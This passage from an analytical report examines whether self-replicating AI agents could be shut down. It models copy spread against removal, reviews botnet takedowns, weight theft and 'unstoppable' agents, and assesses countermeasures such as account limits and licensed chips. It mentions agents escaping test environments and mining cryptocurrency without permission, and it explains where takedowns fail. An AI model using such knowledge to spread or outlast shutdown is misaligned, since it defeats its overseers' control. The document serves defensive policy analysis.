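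Zhou and Freeman concede the point about the login and describe their result as an upper bound on real-world success. Some open-weight models can now get past real defences. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own. That doesn't show that a model small enough to run on a group of television boxes could do the same.

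For anyone planning a shutdown, the worm's reliance on a separate server is a more serious limitation than the missing login, because a worm that needs such a server can spread to many homes and still have a single point of failure. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Zhou and Freeman's statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Saxton also tried a much smaller model, with 1 billion weights, on the cheap computer that runs part of his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but turned "about a third" into 33, then switched on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. One evening with one tiny model is weak evidence about models 26 times its size, but it shows that a model can run on a household computer and still be far from reliable.

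### Agents made of a few text files

An agent could also spread without copying any weights. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular in early 2026, stores what distinguishes one agent from another (its instructions, personality and notes) in a few text files that total about 50 kilobytes. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are more than two million times as large. Anyone can download the harness, so the agent only has to copy the text files, and a $5 server is enough to run the copy.

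This is a dependent copy, but it doesn't depend on any particular model. If one provider refuses to serve it, the agent can switch to a model from another provider where it has an account. Whether it is still the same agent is partly a matter of definition. It has the same written goals and remembers the same events, but it may be much more or less capable than before.

Refusing inference still works against such agents if enough providers do it. If 1,000 copies each have accounts at the same three model providers, they can all carry on until all three refuse them. They then stop, unless they can reach a fourth provider or an open-weight model on somebody's own hardware. Each provider also has to recognise the copies' requests, which is difficult when many paying customers run agents on the same harness for ordinary purposes.

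Even if only the providers of the best models cut the copies off, that could help. The copies would have to use weaker models, and might become worse at earning money, finding new servers and fixing their own mistakes.

Somebody has to pay for each server and each request, so closing an account or blocking a payment can also stop a copy, even if nobody knows where its harness runs. Free hosting and cryptocurrency make this less dependable. It does not work against a self-contained copy on a hijacked television box, because the box's owner pays for the electricity and there is no inference bill. The company that hosts a text-based agent can also delete its server, like any other VM, once it knows which one to delete.

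Such agents could become harder to stop over time even if none of them is trying to. Each copy can rewrite its own files. A copy with notes that help it find cheap hosting will tend to last longer and leave more copies, which inherit the notes. After many generations, most surviving agents would descend from those best at spreading. Zhou and Freeman's experiment with notes gives some reason to take this seriously, although it tested only a model's setup, not survival on the open internet.

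### The arithmetic of spread and removal

The success of a takedown depends on how fast people remove copies compared with how fast the remaining ones multiply. Suppose every copy reproduces at the same steady rate, suitable machines never run out, and the number of copies doubles every three days. Zhou and Freeman give no exact figure, but three days fits their "doubling time of days". If nobody removes any copies, 1,000 would double ten times in 30 days, reaching about a million.

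If the number of copies doubles every three days, each copy makes an average of 0.231 new ones a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3), or one every 4.3 days. This is longer than the doubling time because the new copies also make copies.

The average copy therefore leaves 0.231 × L successors, where L is the number of days it lasts before somebody removes it. The population grows if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, which happens only when the average copy lasts less than about 4.3 days. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for diseases and call the number of successors the reproduction number. The table assumes that every copy has the same chance of removal each day, and starts with 1,000 copies.

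| Average life of a copy | Successors per copy | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | No limit | 1,024,000 |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 377,000 |
| 10 days | 2.3 | 51,000 |
| 4.3 days | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 3 days | 0.7 | 46 |
| 2 days | 0.5 | Probably none |

Under the same assumption, an average life of 4.3 days means half of all copies are gone within three days of starting. To shrink the population, defenders have to halve it in less time than it would otherwise take to double.

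A single large shutdown delays the copies' growth but does not change this balance. Suppose a coordinated operation removes 99% of a million copies in one day. The remaining 10,000 need 6.6 doublings, or about 20 days, to get back to a million. If the operation removed 99.9%, recovery would take about 30 days. Each further tenfold cut in the number of survivors adds only ten days, although the last few copies are usually the hardest to find.

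These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. If the population doubled every day, defenders would have to shut down each copy in less than 1.4 days on average to stop it from growing, and the population would recover from a 99% shutdown in about a week. If it doubled every week, defenders would have about ten days per copy, and recovery would take more than six weeks.

Stopping a few copies is also much easier than stopping many, even at the same rate of removal. If copies last an average of ten days, each leaves an average of 2.3 successors, so a large population grows. But a single copy may be removed before it makes any, and its whole line has about a 43% chance of dying out by luck. The chance that the lines of ten copies all die out is about 0.02%.

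### What would slow the growth

The supply of machines is limited. Suppose there are 1.3 million suitable devices, as many as in the criminal network that Google disrupted, and each can hold one copy. As the devices fill up, more attempts land on machines that already have a copy. After 30 days without removal, 1,000 copies would have become about 573,000, instead of the million they would reach if machines were unlimited. If each copy needed 15 devices, there would be room for only about 87,000 copies.

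Growth would probably slow before then, because copies would take the easiest machines first. Guan and colleagues' worm, for instance, had still not reached every machine after a week. Manufacturers and owners would also fix some flaws once they knew about them. If someone removes a copy without fixing the flaw, the machine may get another copy the next day.

Assuming that all copies are removed equally fast errs in the other direction. Suppose 90% of new copies land on monitored machines, where they last two days on average, and the other 10% land on forgotten ones, where they last 60. Copies then last 7.8 days on average (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60), and each leaves an average of 1.8 successors. The population grows even though defenders quickly remove nine copies out of ten, and an official who saw only the monitored machines would think the takedown was working.

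### How long detection takes

People have to find a copy before they can remove it. A typical organisation takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to Mandiant, and in that time a population that doubles every three days grows tenfold. If each copy had an even chance of lasting ten days, it would leave about 3.3 successors, well above the threshold of 1. The ten days cover only detection, and somebody still has to remove the copy.

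The comparison may be too pessimistic, because Mandiant's figure covers separate intrusions. Once people have found one copy of a worm, they may know what to look for and find the rest much faster. Air and colleagues' agents left different signs from run to run, which would make the other copies harder to find. But even a small model takes up several gigabytes, and 量子位 notes that a network operator could see a television box repeatedly transferring that much data.

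The comparison may be too optimistic for households. The organisations in Mandiant's figure often have security staff, while a family with a television box has nobody whose job is to check it. The family also wouldn't get a bill like the one that exposed the runaway cloud agent within a day.

*Greedyrat Turns Android TV Boxes Into a Money-Printing Cloud Phone Farm* (Alex.Turing, 2026) describes a network of hijacked Android TV boxes. A security laboratory began investigating the network after capturing a suspicious program on 14 July 2026, and published its account 139 days later. When the investigation began, one of the network's internet addresses was already receiving tens of millions of queries and ranked among the 20,000 most popular in the world. The case shows that a network of such devices can become very large before a specialist laboratory starts to investigate it. It does not give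 a detection time, because investigators may have acted on the findings before publication and nobody has shown how long the network had been running before July.

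## How human adversaries get around a shutdown

The operators of a network like that one make money from it. When a security company cuts off some of the boxes, the operators can rent new servers, hijack other boxes or rewrite their software. An AI acting alone would have to do all of that itself.

Suppose the coding agent runs on an open-weight model and an administrator deletes its VM. The shutdown is final if that was the only copy and nobody wants the agent back. But an employee who wants it back may have the weights and the harness on a drive at home, and could restart the agent that evening under another account. Even an administrator who handled the shutdown correctly has no authority over that drive.

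People can also supply what agents lacked in tests. Every model the AI Security Institute tested in 2025 failed the identity check, which a human accomplice could pass with a passport. An accomplice may also have money or a building full of computers.

### People who launch an agent on purpose

Air and colleagues argue that criminals and government-aligned groups have reasons to release a self-replicating agent. They might want to gather intelligence, evade sanctions, or keep their access to a hacked network while its owners try to remove them. In the last case, the agent's purpose is to outlast a shutdown.

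Launching a self-copying agent would not cost much. The Qwen models that copied themselves are free to download, and so are the harnesses they ran in. Two of those models have 27 and 35 billion weights, below the 40 billion limit that the research group Epoch AI uses for a top consumer graphics card. Whoever launches such an agent could keep a working copy on a gaming computer at home, where no cloud provider can delete it.

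The models often refused to take part in the experiments, but Air and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can remove this tendency to refuse with further training. The owner of a closed model can add safeguards and close the accounts of people who misuse it, but no company can do either for an open-weight model.

### When thieves have the weights

Once someone steals a closed model's weights, the developer can no longer cut off the thief's access by refusing inference, and may never find out where the model is running.

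A gang that stole the assumed 5-trillion-weight model would need about 63 linked accelerators to run it. It would probably have to rent them, and the data centre's operator could cut off its access. A government that stole the model could run it in its own data centre. Only that government's officials would then have the authority to stop it, and they might be the ones who ordered the theft.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) sorts the attackers who might try to steal weights into five classes, based on the rough resources behind a single operation.

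| Class of attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Professionals looking for an easy target | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state hacking agencies, on an ordinary operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

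These classes date from before AI agents could do much of the hacking, so their numbers of people and months are now a poor guide to what a small team can do. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through another company's software. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's flaw-reporting programme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

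The same month, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. An insider can do a syndicate's work on a much smaller budget because they already have access to the building and its systems.

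Nobody reached the model weights in either case, but neither case was much of a test of how well the companies protect them. Cathedral's agents got into business systems, which a company can keep separate from the machines that hold its models, and the charge against the engineer concerns a conference room.

### How TrickBot's operators rebuilt

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that someone controls remotely. Police and companies have shut down many botnets whose operators fought back. The records of these shutdowns are the best public evidence of how long a shutdown lasts when people resist it.

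*Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (Bajak, 2020) reports that in October 2020 the operators of TrickBot were using more than a million hijacked computers to rob bank accounts and spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Microsoft and its partners wanted to keep TrickBot from disrupting the US election on 3 November. They obtained a court order and went after the much smaller number of servers that controlled the hijacked computers, rather than trying to clean the computers themselves.

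Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that after about a week, the company had disabled 62 of the 69 servers it had identified. The operators had tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft had disabled all but one of those, for a total of 120 of 128, or 94%. In that week, the operators had tried to replace most of the servers they started with.

Microsoft kept up by returning to court for new orders and getting help from hosting companies. It could find a new server, identify the host, settle the legal basis and get the server disabled in under three hours. One host acted within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft. Seven of the original servers took longer to disable because they were hijacked household devices. Internet providers were also trying to clean routers the gang was using while keeping the customers who owned them online.

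The operation seems to have succeeded in the short term. Microsoft reported that the gang was setting up servers instead of starting new attacks, and had turned to a rival group for help. CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* (2020) also describes encouraging signs after some initial doubts.

Intel 471, a company that tracks cybercriminals, judged that TrickBot was unlikely to shut down without successful police action. Even if somebody disinfected every computer at once, it said, the operators would have "little problem rebuilding the botnet with new infections".

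That forecast held up for at least the next year. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted over 140,000 new victims in 149 countries during the 11 months after the operation. TrickBot topped the company's list of the most common malware in May, June and September 2021. The drop from a million to 140,000 may not reflect a large improvement, because the two figures come from different organisations that counted in different ways.

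### Why Emotet came back

Emotet was a harder target than TrickBot, and police went further against it. It began in 2014 as a program for stealing from bank accounts. Its operators later hired it out to other criminals, who used it to install their own malware on people's computers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Eurojust, the EU agency through which prosecutors cooperate, says the operators used several hundred servers around the world.

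In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of those servers from the inside. Investigators found the addresses of about 1.6 million infected computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. The computers were already set to download updates from Emotet's servers, so police replaced the malware there with their own file. The gang could no longer reach any computer that had downloaded this file.

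On 25 April, police used their control of the network to uninstall Emotet from all the infected computers. Emotet returned in mid-November, almost ten months after the takedown, when computers that already had TrickBot began to install it, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021).

The January operation had not removed malware that other criminals had installed through Emotet, such as TrickBot. Some of the computers through which Emotet returned may therefore have originally caught TrickBot from Emotet. Each gang could in effect help the other recover, and the police had dealt fully with only one of them.

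At first the new Emotet was small. The Record quotes researchers who saw no active distribution yet, and adds that regaining its old size within months would be very hard. But Ladutska and colleagues soon measured its activity at at least half the January 2021 level, and it was still rising in December.

An AI's operators could rebuild in the same way, even with no copy still running, if they had kept the weights and harness somewhere the police hadn't looked. A drive in a drawer uses no electricity and sends no traffic, so nobody can detect it from outside.

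### Makers, hosts and governments that do not help

Both of those operations depended on companies and authorities that wanted to help. The networks of hijacked Android TV boxes show how much harder a shutdown is when some of them do not.

The company HUMAN Security found the first of these networks, BADBOX, in 2023 and observed about 74,000 devices, according to Zorz's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (2026). BADBOX's 2025 successor, BadBox 2.0, had over 10 million devices in 222 countries and territories. Criminals used the devices to fake ad views and to rent out the owners' internet connections. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) says the malware was already on the devices when people bought them.

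In March 2025, HUMAN, Google, the security firm Trend Micro and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation set out to disrupt BadBox 2.0. CyberSec24's *BADBOX Malware Returns on Cheap Android Streaming Devices* (2026) reports that efforts against the network cut over 500,000 devices off from their control servers, and that Google removed 24 related apps from its store. If that figure for devices and the 10 million date from about the same time, the defenders cut off about one device in twenty.

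In July 2025, Google sued the operators in a New York federal court. The defendants were 25 unnamed people in China (Constantinescu (2025), in *Google Sues 25 in China Over Alleged BadBox 2.0 Botnet Operation*). An American court can order companies within its reach to block a botnet's servers, but it can't send police to arrest people in China. The security technologist Bruce Schneier described the lawsuit as a private company "stepping into a regulatory void left by governments" (Schneier (2025), in *Google Sues the Badbox Botnet Operators*).

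BADBOX 3.0 followed in 2026. At its peak it produced about 40 billion ad requests a day, more than 4% of the traffic HUMAN observed from internet-connected televisions. Its operators had reused parts of both earlier versions, including, under a new name, a network for renting out home connections that HUMAN had exposed in 2025. They also kept their software with several hosts, so no single company could cut off access to it. HUMAN disrupted this version too, but expects the operators to adapt, as they did after the 2025 takedown, according to the security news site ThreatRoundup (2026).

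HUMAN's researchers tie BADBOX 3.0 to an electronics manufacturer in China. Google makes a stronger claim about XCPE, the network of 1.3 million TV boxes that it disrupted in 2026. In *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026), Google says with high confidence that the manufacturer, Videostrong, built the backdoor on purpose and sold access to criminals. Krebs (2026) reports in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that Google has severed ties with Videostrong and used legal action to take down the servers behind the botnet.

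| Botnet | Size | Who acted | What they stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot | Over 1 million computers | Microsoft and partners, October 2020 | 120 of 128 known servers | Still infecting computers throughout the next 11 months |
| Emotet | About 1.6 million computers | Authorities in eight countries, January 2021 | All contact between the gang and infected computers, then the malware itself | Returned after almost ten months |
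| BadBox 2.0 | Over 10 million devices | HUMAN, Google and partners, from March 2025 | Contact with over 500,000 devices | A successor set a record for advertising fraud in 2026 |
| XCPE | Over 1.3 million TV boxes | Google and partners, announced November 2026 | The backdoor and its control servers | Too recent to judge |

The table should not be read as a failure rate for takedowns, because these are famous cases and a botnet that never came back would attract less attention. Large takedowns continue. In March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada took down servers behind four botnets that had infected a total of over 3 million devices, according to Reuters' *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide* (2026).

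Hosting companies can be as unhelpful as manufacturers. During the Emotet operation, the FBI told more than 20 American hosting companies that the gang was using addresses on their systems, and notified authorities in over 50 countries about hundreds more. Whoever receives such a notice decides whether to act on it. If the operators of an AI agent kept one copy with a host that ignored these notices, they could use it to rebuild the rest of their network.

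A government can sometimes act without the host's agreement. While Microsoft was preparing its case against TrickBot, US Cyber Command, a military hacking unit, was reportedly running its own operation against the botnet. But attacking a data centre that another government is protecting could start a much larger conflict than attacking a criminal's rented server, so officials would hesitate even if they knew which building to target.

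### Botnets have a centre

An AI network could be harder to take down than any of these botnets, because in every case the defenders attacked the means of control. TrickBot had roughly one known server for every 8,000 infected computers. Cutting off the servers left the computers infected but idle, because they depended on the servers for instructions.

Self-contained copies of an AI would not have to wait for instructions from a central source. The police reached 1.6 million computers infected with Emotet because those computers downloaded software from such a source. If the copies never did this, the police would have no such channel, and somebody would have to deal with the machines one by one.

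People who launch agents for profit would probably keep some control over them, because they need to direct the copies and collect the proceeds. Police can look for the systems they use to do this and seize them. An agent that spreads for a gang may therefore have a central control system much like Emotet's. The worm in Anthropic's tests was also directed from a server. An agent is harder to stop if the person who launches it only wants to cause damage and doesn't care about controlling what it does afterward.

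### Helpers that an AI recruits or pays

So far the people have been in charge, but an AI that nobody launched could also look for people to help it, and they would not necessarily have to share its aims. Emotet's operators rented out access to hijacked computers for years, and Videostrong sold access to its customers' television boxes. The operators of BADBOX 3.0 supplied home internet connections to eleven networks, ten of them commercial services. Sellers in such markets want to be paid, and may not know or ask whether a customer is a person.

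Some agents have shown that they can get money, or at least try to. In the AI Security Institute's tests, models persuaded simulated people to pay them. Live Science also mentions an experimental agent that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, which scientists linked with the Chinese company Alibaba described in December 2025. Neither finding involves an AI that paid someone to keep it running, so this route is an inference from separate abilities.

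A helper would matter most after a shutdown. If one person agreed to keep the weights on a drive and start them again a month later, deleting every running copy would only interrupt the AI. But investigators can look for helpers and use payments to trace one to the next. Helpers can also talk to the police, keep the money without doing the work, or change their minds.

### Agents built to have no owner

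Some developers want an agent that nobody, including themselves, can stop. Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed founders, developers and experts in this field for *Trustless Autonomy* (2025). The agents they studied control their own cryptocurrency and sometimes their own social media accounts. These agents run on systems meant to prevent anyone, even the developer, from tampering with them.

The developers have a respectable reason to give up the power to stop an agent and change its instructions. If the agent manages other people's money, a developer with that power could also steal the money. A developer who gives it up doesn't have to ask those people for their trust. But an honest developer would need the same power if the agent malfunctioned, and Hu, Liu and Rong see a tension between making agents independent and building them on language models that still make things up.

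Most such "unstoppable" agents can still be stopped. The design prevents the developer and the account holder from shutting the agent down, but the data centre's operator still can, and so can the model provider if the agent depends on a model that runs elsewhere.

The design changes how many people must act to stop an agent. If the agent has money and can rent a new machine whenever it loses one, an operator who shuts it off stops it only until it moves. To stop it permanently, every operator who would otherwise accept its money must refuse it, or someone must cut off the money. The agent also has no owner whom a court could order to stop it, and no other defendant could comply with such an order.

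### What a takedown still achieves

An incomplete takedown can still prevent a lot of damage. Before the police acted, Emotet infected a school district in North Carolina, disabled its network for about two weeks and cost it over $1.4 million. Ladutska and colleagues put the total damage from Emotet at about $2.5 billion. If that damage had built up evenly since 2014, ten months without Emotet would have prevented around $300 million in damage. The US Department of Justice puts the total only in the hundreds of millions, which would reduce the saving to tens of millions. Some of Emotet's customers presumably hired other botnets instead, so the real saving was smaller than either estimate.

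Takedowns also cost the operators money. HUMAN Security says its goal with BadBox 2.0 is to "demonetize" the people behind it (*Satori Perspectives*, 2025). Criminals may give up on a business that no longer makes money. That pressure would work on a gang that uses an AI agent for fraud, but not on a government that wants to gather intelligence or a person who wants to cause harm.

Police can also arrest people. Ukrainian police identified two participants in Emotet and raided a home, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021). Unlike deleting a server, an arrest removes someone who knows how to rebuild the network, though it may not remove everyone who does. Russian authorities arrested the operators of an earlier program called Dyre, and in 2016 TrickBot appeared as its successor, with much of the same code.

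Several security specialists doubt that AI changes this threat much. Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, pointed out that "malware has been moving copies of itself around for decades". He added that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new victim would make an attacker very easy to notice. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, told Live Science that Palisade's agent was "more a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins thinks self-replication is probably less urgent for now than ransomware and stolen passwords.

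An ordinary criminal today probably has easier ways to make money than installing a 119 GB model on every victim's machine. Size is less of an obstacle for the small models that Zhou and Freeman tested, and it is not an obstacle for agents made of a few text files. If a self-replicating agent is just another kind of malware, Emotet and TrickBot are the right precedents for shutting it down, and both survived the largest operations that governments and companies mounted against them.

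Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, told The Guardian that people may soon have no way to stop a rogue AI because it could copy itself to thousands of computers, Landymore reports. For that to happen, the AI would have to do for itself what TrickBot's operators did in October 2020, when they found dozens of new servers in a week while a large company was hunting for them. As long as agents remain as weak at hiding as METR found them to be, human help will improve an AI's chances of surviving a determined takedown.

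## Measures that keep copies within reach of a shutdown

The TrickBot botnet was running on more than a million computers by the time Microsoft acted against it. Other measures apply earlier and are meant to keep copies where a responsible person can find them and switch them off. These measures support different premises of the argument from shutdown, and some have not been put into practice.

| Measure | Premises it supports | Status in December 2026 |
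|---|---|---|
| Limits on an agent's account | Locating copies, acting faster than they spread | In use, but each company chooses its own limits |
| Records of running agents | Noticing, locating copies | Billing records in use; registers of agents left to each company |
| Protection of weights | Locating copies, authority over the machines | In use for closed models, impossible for open-weight ones |
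| Identity checks on cloud customers | Authority over the machines | Required in the US only in certain export cases |
| Secure household devices | Acting faster than copies spread | Uneven |
| Chips that need a licence to run | Authority over the machines, acting faster than copies spread | Proposed |

### Limits on what an account can create

An administrator can restrict which machines an agent may order, how many it may run at once, how much it may spend and how long each machine lasts. A limit on the number of machines applies as soon as the agent requests another one. A spending cap may take effect too late, since AWS's budget limits rely on cost data that can be a day old.

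Cloud providers can impose limits too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to control computing power by how close they are to being usable. Suspending accounts and restricting customers' access to accelerators are among the few that providers already use widely. Expiry dates for rented machines are less common, because a machine normally runs until somebody deletes it.

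Suppose the software company limits its coding agent's account to five VMs at a time. The cloud system deletes each VM after 24 hours unless an employee renews it, and the agent needs an employee's approval to replace one that has expired. If all five are running when the last employee leaves on Friday evening, the cloud system will have deleted them all by Saturday evening, even if nobody notices anything wrong. With one accelerator per VM, at the $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues give, the agent could spend at most $240 in that time.

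Replacement machines need approval because an agent could otherwise keep its work running past the 24-hour limit by moving it to a new VM every day. The size of the machines matters as well. The agent that ran up the $6,531 bill began with five large machines, which a limit of five would have allowed.

Five VMs can hold more than five copies, because one VM can run several harnesses, but those copies all stop when the system deletes the VM. A copy in another account or on a stranger's computer keeps running after all five VMs are deleted. Deletion also doesn't remove anything else that has left the account. For example, deleting the machine that Claude Mythos 5 worked on would not have removed its program from the 15 outside systems that had installed it. A day is also long compared with the 30 to 60 minutes that a replication took in Air and colleagues' tests.

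If each VM needs a two-minute renewal every day, five VMs take ten minutes of staff time a day, but 500 take almost 17 hours, or about the full working day of two employees. Staff with that many requests may start to approve them without looking, in which case the expiry date gives no protection.

A missed renewal interrupts the agent's work. According to the argument from long tasks, the risk of interruption gives an agent a reason to want a second machine elsewhere. The company can weaken that reason by saving the work regularly so that a new agent can continue it.

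### Records of who is responsible for what

For billing and fraud detection, cloud providers already record which accelerators each account uses, for how many hours and with how much network traffic. These records identify the account that pays, but they don't show which agent is on a machine or which employee started it.

A company can keep its own register listing each agent's machines, logins, end date and the person responsible for it. If the cloud account lists 40 machines and only 38 of them are in the register, an administrator can investigate the other two. This gives the company a way to check for what METR calls rogue deployments.

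The register is useful only if it is kept current. When an agent's listed owner leaves, the agent has no owner in practice, so the company needs a rule that such agents stop until somebody else takes them on. The comparison also covers only accounts the company knows about. Billing records have the same gap on a larger scale because, as Ansari notes, each provider sees only its own customers, and none sees hardware that a customer owns.

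Providers could also monitor activity patterns on their machines. In cooperative settings, software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy. But a copy of an existing model runs inference and may never train anything. If such a detector wrongly flagged 5% of 100,000 ordinary jobs, the provider would have to investigate 5,000 false alarms. Even a perfect detector would only identify AI work, most of which is legitimate work by paying customers.

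Power meters have a similar limit. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, which a data centre's meter shows clearly. The same amount spread across 30,000 television boxes would add 5 watts to each, and no household would see anything unusual.

### Keeping the weights in one place

A developer cannot shut off copies that run on stolen weights, so protecting the weights does more to make a later shutdown effective than any other measure the developer controls.

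Developers can encrypt the stored weights, restrict which people and programs may read them, and limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If a developer set that limit at 100 megabits a second, copying out the assumed 5-trillion-weight model would take more than four and a half days, instead of 11 hours on the faster connection. Ordinary customers would hardly notice, since that is enough to send about two million words of text every second. Copying out a model with 27 billion weights would still take only 36 minutes, so this limit protects large models much better than small ones.

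The AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, some of which used encrypted weights, are too old to show how well such defences would work against current models. A defence that stops a weaker model may not stop a more capable one, just as a defence that stops an amateur human attacker may not slow a state agency.

Some chips, including Nvidia's widely used H100 accelerator, also have an isolated area that hides a program's code and data even from the machine's owner. Ansari reports that the H100's isolated area did not yet work across several accelerators at once, as a very large model requires, and that researchers have repeatedly found flaws in similar technology on Intel's processors.

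The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of certain model weights, though such controls could not have helped with open-weight models. The government never enforced the rule. In November 2026 it formally withdrew most of it, including the category for weights, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

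### Knowing who rents the machine

Identity checks on customers help a cloud provider know whom to contact when it finds a suspicious machine. A full check would establish who the customer is, who owns and runs the business, and what the machines are for. Ansari considers this straightforward for a single provider and rates it as a near-term measure. But providers do not coordinate, so a customer turned away by one can go to another, perhaps in a country that does not require such checks.

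The United States has come close to requiring American cloud firms to check the identity of foreign customers. A 2023 executive order called for these checks, and the Commerce Department proposed a rule for them in January 2024. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025. AGORA's database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Ansari treats the order as a working precedent for identity checks, which seems too strong if the rule never took effect.

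The rules now in force aim instead to keep advanced computing power away from certain countries. A January 2026 US rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows certain chip exports to China only if the recipient checks its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote access. A broader rule followed on 19 November. Until then, a data centre abroad could rent out computing power to customers in countries to which the chips themselves could not be shipped without a licence, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

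The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres, chip factories and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres already supplying these companies at that scale have 90 days to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

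Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 points each. The assumed 5-trillion-weight model would need 63 accelerators, about a twelfth of that number, and Qwen3.6-27B needs one. The rule may therefore make it harder for a foreign company to train a large model, but a copy of an AI could run on hardware far below the threshold.

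Extending identity checks to small customers would burden many honest people, including every student who rents a $5 server. It would also fail to catch criminals who use stolen credentials, like those who stole the three-person agency's cloud keys. A perfect check would have led the provider to the agency, which would still help because the agency has the authority to close the account.

### Securing household devices

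None of these measures apply to a television box in someone's home. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make devices harder for AI models to infect, but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

Making devices harder to infect mostly means ordinary security: requiring a login for every way into a device, giving each device sold a different password, and providing updates for as long as people are likely to use it. The login requirement alone would have made Zhou and Freeman's replication test harder.

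In the earlier arithmetic, a copy that lasts ten days leaves 2.3 successors. If copies try devices at random and every attempt on a secured device fails, the population shrinks once more than 57% of devices are secure (1 − 1/2.3). If copies last 30 days and leave 6.9 successors each, the threshold rises to 86%. Epidemiologists calculate the vaccination rate needed to stop a disease in the same way.

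Securing even half of the devices would also make a takedown easier, because it would double the time defenders have to remove each copy, from 4.3 days to about 8.7.

It is hard to get even half of them. A company that sells a box for $55 earns little by supporting it for years, and buyers in the shop can't tell which boxes will be supported. Since April 2024, British law has barred makers of connected devices from shipping them all with the same default password, but that doesn't protect boxes people bought earlier. Passwords also don't help when the manufacturer itself built the backdoor, as Google says Videostrong did.

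### Chips that stop unless someone renews them

All of the switches described so far need somebody to act when something goes wrong. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that stop unless somebody keeps giving them permission to run.

The design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an accelerator. Each controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data, and each holds an allowance. Renewal takes four steps:

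1. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever has authority to approve the chip's use.
2. That authority signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is the licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a matching public key built into its circuitry.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance.

Each licence is valid for only one random number, so an old licence won't work. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops performing its function and the chip produces faulty results.

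Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. In the earlier example of twenty copies on twenty owners' computers, somebody had to persuade every owner to act. If their chips need licences, the authority can refuse the next renewal, and all twenty copies will stop even if none of the owners respond.

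The same property means that a data centre also stops if it loses its connection to the authority. To guard against this, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. But longer licences mean slower shutdowns. If a licence covers three days of full use, a busy chip can run for up to three days after the authority decides to stop it. In that time, a population of copies that doubles every three days could double once.

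A licence also applies to a chip, whatever program is running on it. If a forgotten copy were running on an accelerator in the software company's office, the company would keep renewing the licence for its ordinary work, so someone would still have to notice the copy. Petrie mentions a possible extension that would limit licences to particular weights or approved kinds of work. That might catch the forgotten copy, but some authority would then have to approve what everyone runs.

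Each security block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy only about 0.5% of an H100. The time needed to deploy them is a much bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that controls of this general kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be in use on enough chips. If work began now, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Accelerators sold before then would have no security blocks, and neither would television boxes, because the blocks aren't designed for them.

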